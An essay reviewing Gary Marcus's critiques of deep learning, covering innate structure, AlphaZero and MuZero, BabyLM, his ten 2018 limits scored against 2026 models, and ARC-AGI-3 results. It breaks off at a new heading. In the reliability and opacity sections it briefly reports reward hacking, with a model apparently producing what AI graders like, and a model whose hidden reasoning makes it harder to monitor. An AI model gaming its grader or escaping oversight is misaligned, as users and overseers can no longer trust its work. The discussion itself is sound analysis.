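Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, argues that the old challenge has lost much of its force. Part of the case rests on Lake and Baroni's 2023 result, which looks less secure since Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the network. The rest draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans and does not depend on any experiment. Evans accepted that thoughts have parts but explained this by abilities rather than inner symbols. Someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy uses the same ability both times, their grasp of what happiness is. If people acquire such abilities by learning to use them in many combinations, their thinking can be systematic without a private mental language.

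Queloz then turns from the structure of single thoughts to how well a whole body of thought fits together. A model might understand both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", yet assert the first in one answer and deny it in the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge does not cover this failure. The "hard systematicity challenge" is to build networks that aim for a body of thought with five qualities:

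- **Consistency:** its claims do not contradict one another.
- **Coherence:** they support one another.
- **Comprehensiveness:** it has no important gaps.
- **Principledness:** general principles cover the particular cases.
- **Parsimony:** there are no more principles than necessary.

All five come in degrees, and they can conflict, for example when covering every case requires more principles. Queloz does not ask for perfection, which people do not achieve either. A person who saw a stick look straight in air and bent in water, without caring about the discrepancy, would hardly be treating the two as views of one object. Similarly, a model should tend to avoid contradictions and correct those it makes. Queloz thinks that without this tendency, its statements would not even seem to express beliefs.

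Adding symbols would not be enough to meet this standard. A database can store two contradictory records, and a program can apply a valid rule to both. Symbols make some contradictions easier to detect, but someone still has to design or train the system to look for them and to decide which claim to give up.

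## How much structure must be built in before learning begins?

In Noema, Marcus and LeCun disagreed about whether engineers must build the ability to manipulate symbols into a network or whether the network can learn it. Psychologists have long had the same argument about children. Nativists such as the linguist Noam Chomsky think much of the mind's structure is innate, while empiricists think people acquire most of it through general learning from experience. In machine learning, the dispute is about inductive bias, whatever makes a learner favor some generalizations over others before it sees any data.

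Marcus's copying task shows why every learner needs such a bias. The examples are four even binary numbers, and they fit both "copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits and write 0". Given 1111, people follow the first rule and answer 1111, while Marcus's networks follow the second and answer 1110. Nothing in the data explains the difference.

### Algorithms, formats, knowledge and experience

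Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, puts the question as a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, such as a rule for adjusting weights; r for innate formats for representing things, such as a grid or a tree; k for innate knowledge, such as the rules of a game; and e for experience. In a machine, "innate" means present before training starts. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, and would get everything else from experience.

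Two mathematical results rule out a literal blank slate. David Wolpert's 1996 No Free Lunch theorem implies that a cannot be zero. If every conceivable rule is equally likely, then of the rules that fit the four copying examples, half give an answer to 1111 that ends in 1 and half give one that ends in 0, so no method of guessing can beat a coin toss. A learner does better only when its assumptions suit the problem, and no set of assumptions suits every problem. Stuart Geman and colleagues made a similar case for r in a 1992 paper, and Marcus adds that the choice of format may matter more than the choice of algorithm.

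Marcus cites no such result for k, and a network with random starting weights has no knowledge of its subject in the ordinary sense. Very modest assumptions also satisfy the theorems, such as a neural network's tendency to give similar answers to similar inputs. The theorems therefore show that something must come before learning, but not whether it has to include variables or objects.

### The debates of 2017 and 2018

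LeCun and Marcus debated this at New York University on 5 October 2017. The organisers' announcement, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, contrasted LeCun's reliance on general learning mechanisms with Marcus's call for much more machinery specific to particular domains. Marcus proposed ten candidates:

1. Representations of objects
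2. Structured, algebraic representations
3. Operations over variables
4. A distinction between a kind, such as cats, and its members, such as Felix
5. Ways to represent sets, places, routes, obstacles and individuals that persist over time
6. A way to represent what one can do with an object
7. Continuity in space and time
8. Causality
9. Translational invariance, which means treating an object as the same wherever it appears
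10. The ability to weigh costs against benefits

Gary Marcus took some of the innate mechanisms he proposed from *The Algebraic Mind* and others from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, and later said that he should have included time. The philosopher David Chalmers, who moderated Marcus's debate with Yann LeCun, asked LeCun which of the mechanisms an AI system would need from the start, and LeCun said none.

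Marcus found this odd, because LeCun's own convolutional networks have the ninth item built in, and LeCun had concluded in 1989 that networks generalize better the more knowledge their designers build in. Marcus also cites evidence that animals start with a good deal of structure. Newborn chicks seem to recognise faces, and some animals can walk almost as soon as they are born. One of his human examples, a finding that infants seemed to learn ABA patterns, has since failed a much larger test. The rest of the biological evidence doesn't depend on that finding, but it shows only how evolution equipped animals, and Marcus accepts that what machines need is an open question.

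LeCun defended a milder position on 2 February 2018, in a discussion at Stanford with Christopher Manning, a computational linguist. According to See (2018), who moderated it, both thought structure was necessary. Manning called it a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data. LeCun called it a "necessary evil" because any assumption is wrong for some of the data and may soon be obsolete. He guessed that even convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years. He claimed that a similar network without the built-in constraints would work just as well but take longer to train.

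Manning argued that because language is recursive, with phrases inside phrases, networks for language should be recursive too. He admitted that such networks had produced mixed results. Later language models are evidence for LeCun's position on this point. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) observes that these models seem to have no bias specific to language, yet handle syntax better than any earlier system. But they learn from enormous amounts of text, and Manning's main claim was about learning from less.

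Built-in structure is also hard to distinguish from learned structure, as See points out. Engineers build the attention mechanism into a transformer, but which words it connects depends on the training and the input text.

### What AlphaZero started with

Board games offered a clearer test. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero as starting "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. It lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, a champion chess program.

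AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search, which explores possible moves, the replies to them and so on. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. The search runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that the network rates highly, but also moves it has seldom tried.
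3. The program plays a move, usually one that the search visited often.
4. After the game, gradient descent brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

The search thus gives the network better targets, and a better network makes the search more effective. The network's weights were random at first, so AlphaZero learned for itself which moves are good and which positions are winning. It also rediscovered the 12 most popular human chess openings. Its training took 44 million games of chess, which a person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play.

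Silver and colleagues also list the knowledge they gave AlphaZero. It had the complete rules, which it used to work out the position after each simulated move and to tell when a game was over and who had won. Its inputs and outputs had the shape of the board, and the chess outputs were already divided into queen-like moves, knight moves and special pawn promotions. They do not list the tree search, because they describe it as a general method.

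Marcus objected that programmers had written AlphaZero's tree search rather than leaving the network to learn it. He considered AlphaZero a hybrid, with deep learning inside a symbolic framework, and so closer to what he had been recommending than to a blank slate. He noted that DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games was closer to a blank slate, since it had neither game rules nor a tree search. AlphaZero's built-in structure was also narrower than anything people are likely to be born with. DeepMind used one design for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

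Marcus thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more of the human knowledge. He also expected that a system that played both board games and Atari games would probably need a broader set of innate machinery than either existing system had.

### MuZero learns the rules

DeepMind tested both predictions within two years. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which uses a learned model in place of the rules. One network turns the current position into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored. A third estimates the best moves and the likely result from any hidden state. The search can therefore look ahead without consulting the rules.

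MuZero trains its hidden states only to lead to good predictions of moves, points and results, so they don't have to match a real board. It still receives a list of the legal moves in the current position, but has to predict everything further ahead.

| | Atari program (2015) | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game rules | Not supplied | Supplied | Learned, except for the legal moves in the current position |
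| Tree search | None | Built in | Built in |
| Convolution | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Judgement of moves and positions | Learned | Learned | Learned |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games. Marcus's first prediction was wrong about the rules, because DeepMind removed them without loss of strength. The results also count against his second prediction, because one design handled both board games and Atari games with less built-in game knowledge than AlphaZero had, although it needed an extra network to learn how each game works.

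His argument about the search was stronger. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero without search on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Yet a fully trained MuZero played Atari games well even when it chose moves from the network's initial output alone, without searching. In these games the search mattered more for learning than for playing, while in Go longer searches continued to improve its play.

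### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in knowledge comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of learning by trial and error that AlphaZero uses. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that the same sequence recurs throughout the history of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and eventually a rival approach wins by applying much more computation to search or learning. Sutton thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount.

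In chess, one of Sutton's examples, many researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then used even less of it. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things. He wants them to leave out simple accounts of space and objects, among other ideas, and both space and objects are on Marcus's list.

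Sutton and Marcus can both cite AlphaZero as support because they classify tree search differently. Sutton considers it a general method that makes good use of computation, while Marcus considers it symbolic machinery. The history Sutton recounts is strong evidence against building in more innate knowledge (k in Marcus's formula). It is weaker evidence about built-in algorithms (a) and representational formats (r), since search and learning are themselves algorithms that somebody has to design.

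The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that people designed convolution so that networks would not have to learn translational invariance. Sutton lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision systems keep. Brooks thinks the human ingenuity in AI has moved into choosing network designs and preparing training data. He mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. An engineer could build in colour recognition that works under different lighting, or could collect and label enough pictures to teach it, and Brooks counts both as adding knowledge.

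This is a fair correction to any claim that machines learn without human help, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of work are equally worthwhile. A larger collection of text can improve a model at thousands of tasks, while a hand-built treatment of colour helps with one. Brooks also argued that the growing cost of computation made the approach unsustainable. That forecast looks wrong so far, since companies have gone on to train models on trillions of words.

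### Learning the starting assumptions

Engineers can also let a learning process find the inductive bias. The meta-learning that Lake and Baroni used does this with two loops. The inner loop learns a single task, and the outer loop adjusts the learner's starting point.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, propose two nested loops modelled on evolution. The outer loop would adjust something like a genetic code, which specifies a learner's design and initial weights. In the inner loop, the learner would spend a simulated lifetime acquiring knowledge from its environment. People would write only the environments and the measure of success. This would take a great deal of computation, because each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point, and it might need millions.

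In the paper, LeCun and his co-authors say that animals are "by no means" blank slates at birth, which sounds closer to Marcus than LeCun did in 2017. But they still don't want engineers to write in objects or causality by hand. Marcus had already rejected the idea that evolution is just slow learning. He thinks it produces machinery that contains prior knowledge, so by his definition a learner that came out of the outer loop would have innate structure, whoever or whatever designed it. That leaves a practical disagreement about whether it takes fewer resources for people to write the starting structure or for a computer to search for it.

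The search has worked on a small scale for others besides Lake and Baroni. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used meta-learning to give a network a bias they had chosen. They started with a Bayesian model, which assigns each possible rule an explicit probability before any data is observed. They generated many small learning tasks from this model and trained a network on them. The network acquired the model's bias without having to represent language in the model's symbolic format.

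Varied data can have a similar effect without a separate outer loop, as in Li and Webb's experiments, where variety mattered more than the network's design. All these methods reduce what engineers must build into the network, but someone still has to choose the tasks or the data, which is the kind of hidden human work Brooks had in mind.

### Learning from as few words as a child

Children reach adult-like syntax by about age five, when they have heard some 50 million words, according to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite. A language model trained on a trillion words, a low figure today, gets 20,000 times as many. Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category.

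One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%.

Models do much worse on the constructions that nativists consider most important. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, a child could move the first "is" to the front or move the "is" of the main clause. Both rules give "Is the dog hungry?" They differ only on sentences such as "The dog that is barking is hungry", where the first rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Chomsky argued that children hear too few such sentences to learn the right rule, and that they must therefore have an innate preference for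 rules based on structure. As in the copying task, two rules fit nearly all the data. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, networks trained on conversations with children did not reliably follow the structural rule. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a broader test of such constructions, but barely better than chance on questions.

One would expect weak results if these models start with the wrong preferences for learning grammar. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that a model trained on so little text is "dominated by its inductive bias". Its data cannot correct a poor starting point, though trillions of words might.

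The comparison with children is imperfect because each side has advantages the other lacks. Models may go through their text as many as ten times, whereas children hear each remark once. But children see what people are talking about, and parents point and respond. Researchers have tried adding pictures, with little success so far. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no entry in the picture category had beaten the organisers' own models the year before. Child-directed speech doesn't seem to help models much either. On BLiMP, a model trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children did no better than one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia.

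Bazin and colleagues conclude that, contrary to some researchers' claims, current models do not refute Chomsky's argument. But they do not think the results prove that grammar is innate, since a different network might succeed with the same text.

Data on this scale also seem too scarce for models to learn some of the general mechanisms that larger models acquire. Charpentier and colleagues found that their models could not reliably pick up a task from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the attention heads behind this ability appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, dozens of times what a child hears by the age of five.

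The most successful entries in the 2025 challenge changed the network's design or the way it trained. The most popular idea, presenting simple sentences first as parents might, was less effective. This supports Manning's view that structure matters more when data are scarce. But the winning designs included a model that learns to restore damaged text and another that sends each token through only some of its parts, and neither idea is on Marcus's list.

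## What became of the ten limits listed in 2018?

The amount of data that neural networks need is also the first of the ten limits Marcus listed in *Deep Learning* in January 2018. Nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far", so if a limit has since disappeared, that doesn't mean he was wrong about 2018. The question here is whether each limit still describes the best systems of late 2026.

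In the table, "overtaken" means that current systems do what Marcus said deep learning could not. "Weakened" means that an important part of his claim no longer holds, and "standing" means that the claim describes current systems about as well as it described those of 2018. A claim is "too vague to score" if no result would clearly contradict it.

| Limit | Marcus's claim in 2018 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
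| Data hunger | Networks need huge numbers of examples and cannot learn from a definition | Weakened |
| Shallow transfer | What they learn fails when the situation changes slightly | Overtaken |
| Hierarchical structure | They treat a sentence as a string of words, not as phrases within phrases | Weakened |
| Open-ended inference | They cannot work out what a text leaves unsaid | Weakened |
| Opacity | People cannot see how they reach their answers | Standing |
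| Prior knowledge | They learn each problem in isolation, and common sense is beyond them | Overtaken |
| Causation | They learn what goes together, not what causes what | Weakened |
| Stable world | They work best where the rules never change | Too vague to score |
| Trustworthiness | They are right about most of a domain but easily fooled | Standing |
| Engineering | It is hard to build robust systems with them | Standing |

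### Learning from a few examples

Marcus illustrated data hunger with an invented word, "schmister," meaning a sister over 10 but under 21. Someone who hears this definition once can immediately say whether they or their best friend has a schmister. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition. The image network that started the deep learning boom in 2012 had 60 million weights and trained on roughly a million examples from about a thousand categories.

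The claim about definitions no longer holds, since people now routinely explain new tasks to language models in a sentence or two. Learning a task that nobody explains is a harder test. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released such a test in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small video games made by the foundation's own studio. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody tells them the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and in later levels players must combine what they learned in earlier ones.

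The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number needed by people new to the game, so blind trial and error does badly. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human players had one attempt at each game and received the same information as the AI systems. People could solve every game, while the best AI models scored below 1% in March.

Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This count covers only moves in the game, so a model can reason without limit between them, and that reasoning is expensive. One run of the test at the highest effort cost $17,332, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted. But Marcus's complaint was about how much experience a network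 needs, and Astra needed less than people did to learn these games.

Astra could do this only after training, which still takes far more data than a person ever receives. Networks trained on little data remain much weaker. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles from the foundation's first test. It solved 44% of the evaluation puzzles, though people take about 30 seconds on a typical one. Vakde considers learning from fewer examples the most important problem in AI. The limit therefore still applies to training, but much less to what a trained model can learn afterwards.

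### Transfer to changed situations

Marcus's second limit was that networks learn solutions too narrow to transfer. His main example was Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A popular video claimed that DeepMind's Atari program had realised it should dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus replied that the program had no concept of a tunnel or a wall and had only learned what to do in particular situations.

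His evidence came from Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, who worked at the AI company Vicarious. They trained A3C, a more efficient successor to DeepMind's program, on ordinary Breakout and then changed the game without giving it any more training. They compared it with their own system, which learns explicit rules about how objects affect one another and uses them to plan. These were the average scores:

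| Change to the game | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks that reappear in random places | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network scored 36.33 on the ordinary game, so raising the paddle did not hurt its performance. Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the ordinary game, so readers cannot tell from their results how far it fell. A3C's scores also varied greatly from one game to the next. The comparison is still good evidence that A3C was brittle, but it is weaker evidence that the Schema Network was better in general, because the Schema Network relied on another system to find the objects in the picture.

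Marcus's other example involved reading. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested sixteen systems that answered questions by picking out words from a Wikipedia paragraph. They added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. A program changed the details of the question, invented an answer and combined the two into a statement, and then people corrected the grammar. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", the added sentence could be "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

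The systems' average score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%. Both falls are exaggerated because Jia and Liang counted the worst result from up to five distractors for each question. The weakness was still real, since with one distractor chosen at random, people scored 89.2% and the systems averaged about 47%. It was not peculiar to deep learning, because one of the sixteen systems was a simple statistical model with no neural network, and its score also fell by more than half.

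It also persisted after these systems. In *Power in Numbers* (2024), a model trained without distractors scored 29.3% when each paragraph contained one. Of 100 wrong answers checked, 67 came straight from the distractor. The proposed remedy was to train the model further on paragraphs with four distractors each. Marcus had already said that this kind of remedy broadens the space of training examples without giving networks a general way to go beyond that space.

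ARC-AGI-3 demands much more transfer than a higher paddle does, because every game has its own rules. The foundation rejected a new game if a single program could solve both it and an existing game in less than half the length of two separate programs. Official scores come from games that are not public. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the best official score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

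These scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the program that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. It lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With it, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores and reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The title overstates the harness's contribution. The second harness supplies no knowledge of the games and only lets the model remember what it was thinking, which human players could also do.

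A more serious doubt is whether the models had practised on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, whether companies intended it or not. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours, though its instructions didn't mention it. Scores on those tests have risen steeply. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best models scored 3% on the second test in May 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 91.25% for the winner of that year's competition, in which the winning systems can run offline.

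OpenAI may well have trained Astra on games of this general kind, but Astra still had to work out new rules and goals for itself, whereas moving a paddle by a few pixels was enough to make A3C fail. Marcus's claim about transfer no longer holds, at least for games. Errors caused by irrelevant text are better treated as a reliability problem, and Marcus also listed the distractors under reliability.

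### Nested structure and unstated meaning

A network that treats a sentence as a sequence of words may lose track of which words belong together. In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", the main clause is about the record, and the clause inside it identifies the teenager. Marcus argued that networks learn correlations between features in a flat list and therefore depend on poor substitutes for structure, such as a word's position. His main experimental evidence was an early version of Lake and Baroni's work on SCAN.

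Engineers still don't build phrase structure into a transformer, so Marcus's description of the design remains accurate. But language models' skill with syntax and the editing experiments on GPT-OSS suggest that training supplies much of what the design lacks. Marcus also expected trouble with planning. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote itself plans such as extending one mechanism, retracting another and then shortening the first, and it usually finished in fewer moves than people. Small networks still have difficulty with sentence structures absent from their training data, so the limit is weakened rather than overtaken.

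The next limit is in drawing inferences from text. "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" contain the same words, but only the second means that Mary will be left. Marcus wrote that the systems of 2018 could find answers stated outright in a text, but were much worse at combining several sentences or adding background knowledge. None came close to human accuracy at open-ended inference.

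Current models can draw very long chains of inference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. But a proof can be checked step by step, and Marcus's examples were different, such as guessing a character's intentions from indirect dialogue. In his response to GPT-6 Astra, Marcus predicted that it would do best where answers can be verified and have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

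Early reactions to its successor give this some support. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants. This impression, based on use and other people's comments rather than measurement, suggests that the limit still applies to unstated intentions, though no longer to inference in general.

### Looking inside

A neural network's developers can identify a number inside it only by its location, such as the fifth node of the third layer, whereas a programmer can give a variable a meaningful name, such as "last_character_typed". Marcus thought this opacity could be a liability in medicine and finance, where people might want to know why a system made a particular decision. He also said it was unclear how much opacity would matter in the long run if systems were robust enough.

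Researchers can now explain far more about how neural networks work than they could in 2018. They have traced how Llama completes an ABA pattern and how a small transformer follows a chain of variables. But these explanations cover simple tasks and mostly concern models much weaker than the best ones. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Marcus was disappointed that outsiders knew so little about how it worked, and noted that it appeared harder to monitor than its predecessors.

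Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 are a partial exception. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which means the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Anyone can check a note like this against the game. But Astra got its best scores in the setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize could not read, so the limit still stands.

### Common sense and causes

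In 2018, researchers usually gave a network one self-contained set of data and let it learn everything from that. For example, a system that predicted whether towers of blocks would fall learned from pictures and was not given Newton's laws. Marcus thought this approach could not produce common sense. His example questions included whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. He also wrote that "no training set will tell us" how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes.

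Language models learned a good deal about bicycles, salads and babies from training on trillions of words, and they now routinely answer questions like these. By March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation was making almost the opposite complaint, arguing in *ARC-AGI-3* that models reason well only where they know enough about the subject and can check their answers, while people can reason about unfamiliar things. Astra's later success at games that require very little knowledge weakens that complaint as well.

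Engineers still have no simple way to write a general fact such as "all men are mortal" into a network's weights, and the lack of explicit knowledge may help explain why models make things up. But Marcus's claim that deep learning had little to offer on problems of common sense is out of date.

Causes are harder to learn from text or pictures alone. Taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but neither causes the other. Marcus said that networks learn such correlations but have no built-in way to represent their causes.

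Kansky and colleagues had tested something similar in Breakout. In training, bricks of six colours added a point and bricks of two colours subtracted one, and the bad bricks appeared in random places. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. A player who had learned that colour determined the reward would aim for the good side. The Schema Network did so and averaged 5.77 points. A3C did not favour either side and averaged −3.80, or 1.55 when it also received data about the objects.

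ARC-AGI-3 likewise requires a player to find out what causes what, and ARC Prize concluded that Astra "clears this bar". In a separate trial where Astra could also write and run code, it built a model of a maze with guards and moving patrols, then checked the model's predictions against what happened.

Learning causes is easier in games than elsewhere, because the player can press a key and see the result, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A doctor reading old medical records can't see how the same patient would have fared with a different treatment. Correlations alone often fit several causal explanations. People also have trouble telling these apart without experiments or background knowledge, so it would be unfair to require a network to do it. Astra's ability to learn causes by acting weakens the claim, but its success in these games doesn't show how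 well it would do with messy observations.

### A changing world

Marcus expected deep learning to work better for Go, whose rules never change, than for politics or economics. He warned that networks that predict stock prices might fail as Google Flu Trends did. That service estimated the spread of flu from people's searches and did well at first, but it missed the peak of the 2013 flu season.

This is the only one of the ten headings without "thus far", and the only one that says "may be". The warning that deep learning assumes a largely stable world is sensible, but it applies to anything that learns from the past, and Marcus says that all statistical techniques suffer when their assumptions fail. He does not say how much change a network should be able to handle, or whether networks handle it worse than people or other statistical methods do, so no comparison could prove him wrong. ARC-AGI-3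 is not much of a test here, because the rules differ between games but stay fixed within each one.

### Reliability

When Marcus wrote that networks' answers could not be fully trusted, the best-known examples were errors in image recognition. Networks had mistaken yellow and black stripes for a school bus, a parking sign covered in stickers for a refrigerator, and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Researchers had known about such mistakes since 2013 but had found no robust solution.

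Nothing could refute the claim if it is taken literally, because no system or person deserves complete trust. A fairer test is whether people can rely on a model without checking its work, and they still can't. One reason is that models sometimes state falsehoods fluently. Another is reward hacking, in which a model pursues whatever earns a high mark instead of what the user intended. Mowshowitz warns of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like. The same post quotes results from GDPx, a test on which Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, roughly whether it behaves as it should. That was four times the previous best, partly because Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data, but it is still a low score. The limit still holds, but partly for reasons Marcus did not give. The turtle example involved a failure to recognize an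 object, whereas a model that games its grader may understand the task perfectly well.

His last limit, that deep learning is difficult to engineer with, follows from the others. In 2014, a team at Google had called machine learning a "high-interest credit card" of technical debt, because a system that is quick to get working may be hard to keep working when conditions change. Another researcher, Léon Bottou, pointed out that aircraft engineers build complex systems from simpler ones whose performance they can guarantee, whereas machine learning provides no comparable guarantees.

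OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score on ARC-AGI-3, then tripled it by turning on two settings, one that retained the model's reasoning and one that condensed long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

GPT-6 Astra's results were also hard to predict. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at the lowest reasoning setting and 38.6% at the next one up. More reasoning helped overall, but a little made the score much worse than none. People can now build a working product by writing instructions instead of collecting training data, which is a great practical improvement. But Marcus's objection was that, however easy it was to build something that worked in limited circumstances, it was hard to guarantee that it would work in others.

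### Does deep learning need a supplement?

Marcus's main conclusion from the ten limits was that deep learning must be supplemented by other techniques to reach general intelligence. He compared deep learning to a power screwdriver, which is useful but doesn't replace hammers and pliers. The verdicts on the individual limits don't settle whether he was right, partly because the limits are not independent. Marcus traced many of them to a single problem, generalizing beyond the training space, which he had illustrated with his copying task. Several limits might therefore have weakened together for one reason. Networks may have become better at generalizing beyond their training, which would solve the problem Marcus described. Or their training may have grown so broad that fewer tasks lie outside it, which would leave the problem unsolved.

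The three limits that still hold also have little bearing on how intelligent a system can be. Opacity, unreliability and the lack of guarantees are good reasons to use a model cautiously, but human brains are also opaque and make mistakes.

It is also unclear what counts as a supplement. Marcus suggested looking in four places: learning without labelled data, hybrids with symbolic systems, psychology, and more demanding tests. Learning without labelled data produced modern language models. LeCun had proposed training networks to predict the next frame of a video, and predicting the next word applies the same idea to text. Marcus thought such methods were useful, but he was clearly wrong that they made no advance towards open-ended inference. Although he had suggested this approach as a supplement, it belongs to deep learning, so its success counts against his thesis.

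The record of hybrids on the ARC tests is mixed. In 2020, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the first competition with about 20%. By 2024, networks that continued training during the test reached 53.5% on the same type of puzzle. In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues had language models write the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. This method is very close to what Marcus had recommended. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%, though part of the gain came from replaying the games it first did badly on and keeping the better result. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games outside the public set, using symbols it made up in its own notes. ARC Prize describes it using code only in a separate trial.

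A symbolic program thus greatly helped one model, but a stronger model seems to have managed without it. This is evidence that these games don't require such a program, but Marcus's thesis is about general intelligence. He and ARC Prize both deny that success on ARC-AGI-3 proves a system is generally intelligent.

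## Which predictions about language models held up?

Marcus's ten limits described deep learning as it stood in 2018. He and Davis later tested new language models and published the questions the models got wrong, and several people bet money on what later models would do. Some of the resulting predictions concern a particular example, such as a question about keys left in a pub. Others are that a whole class of problems, such as physical reasoning, will stay hard even if models learn to answer the published examples. The broadest is that bigger models and more data will not be enough for general intelligence. These three kinds of prediction need separate scores, because a model can pass every published example and still be bad at the class, or become good at the class for reasons unrelated to its size.

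### Fifteen prompts

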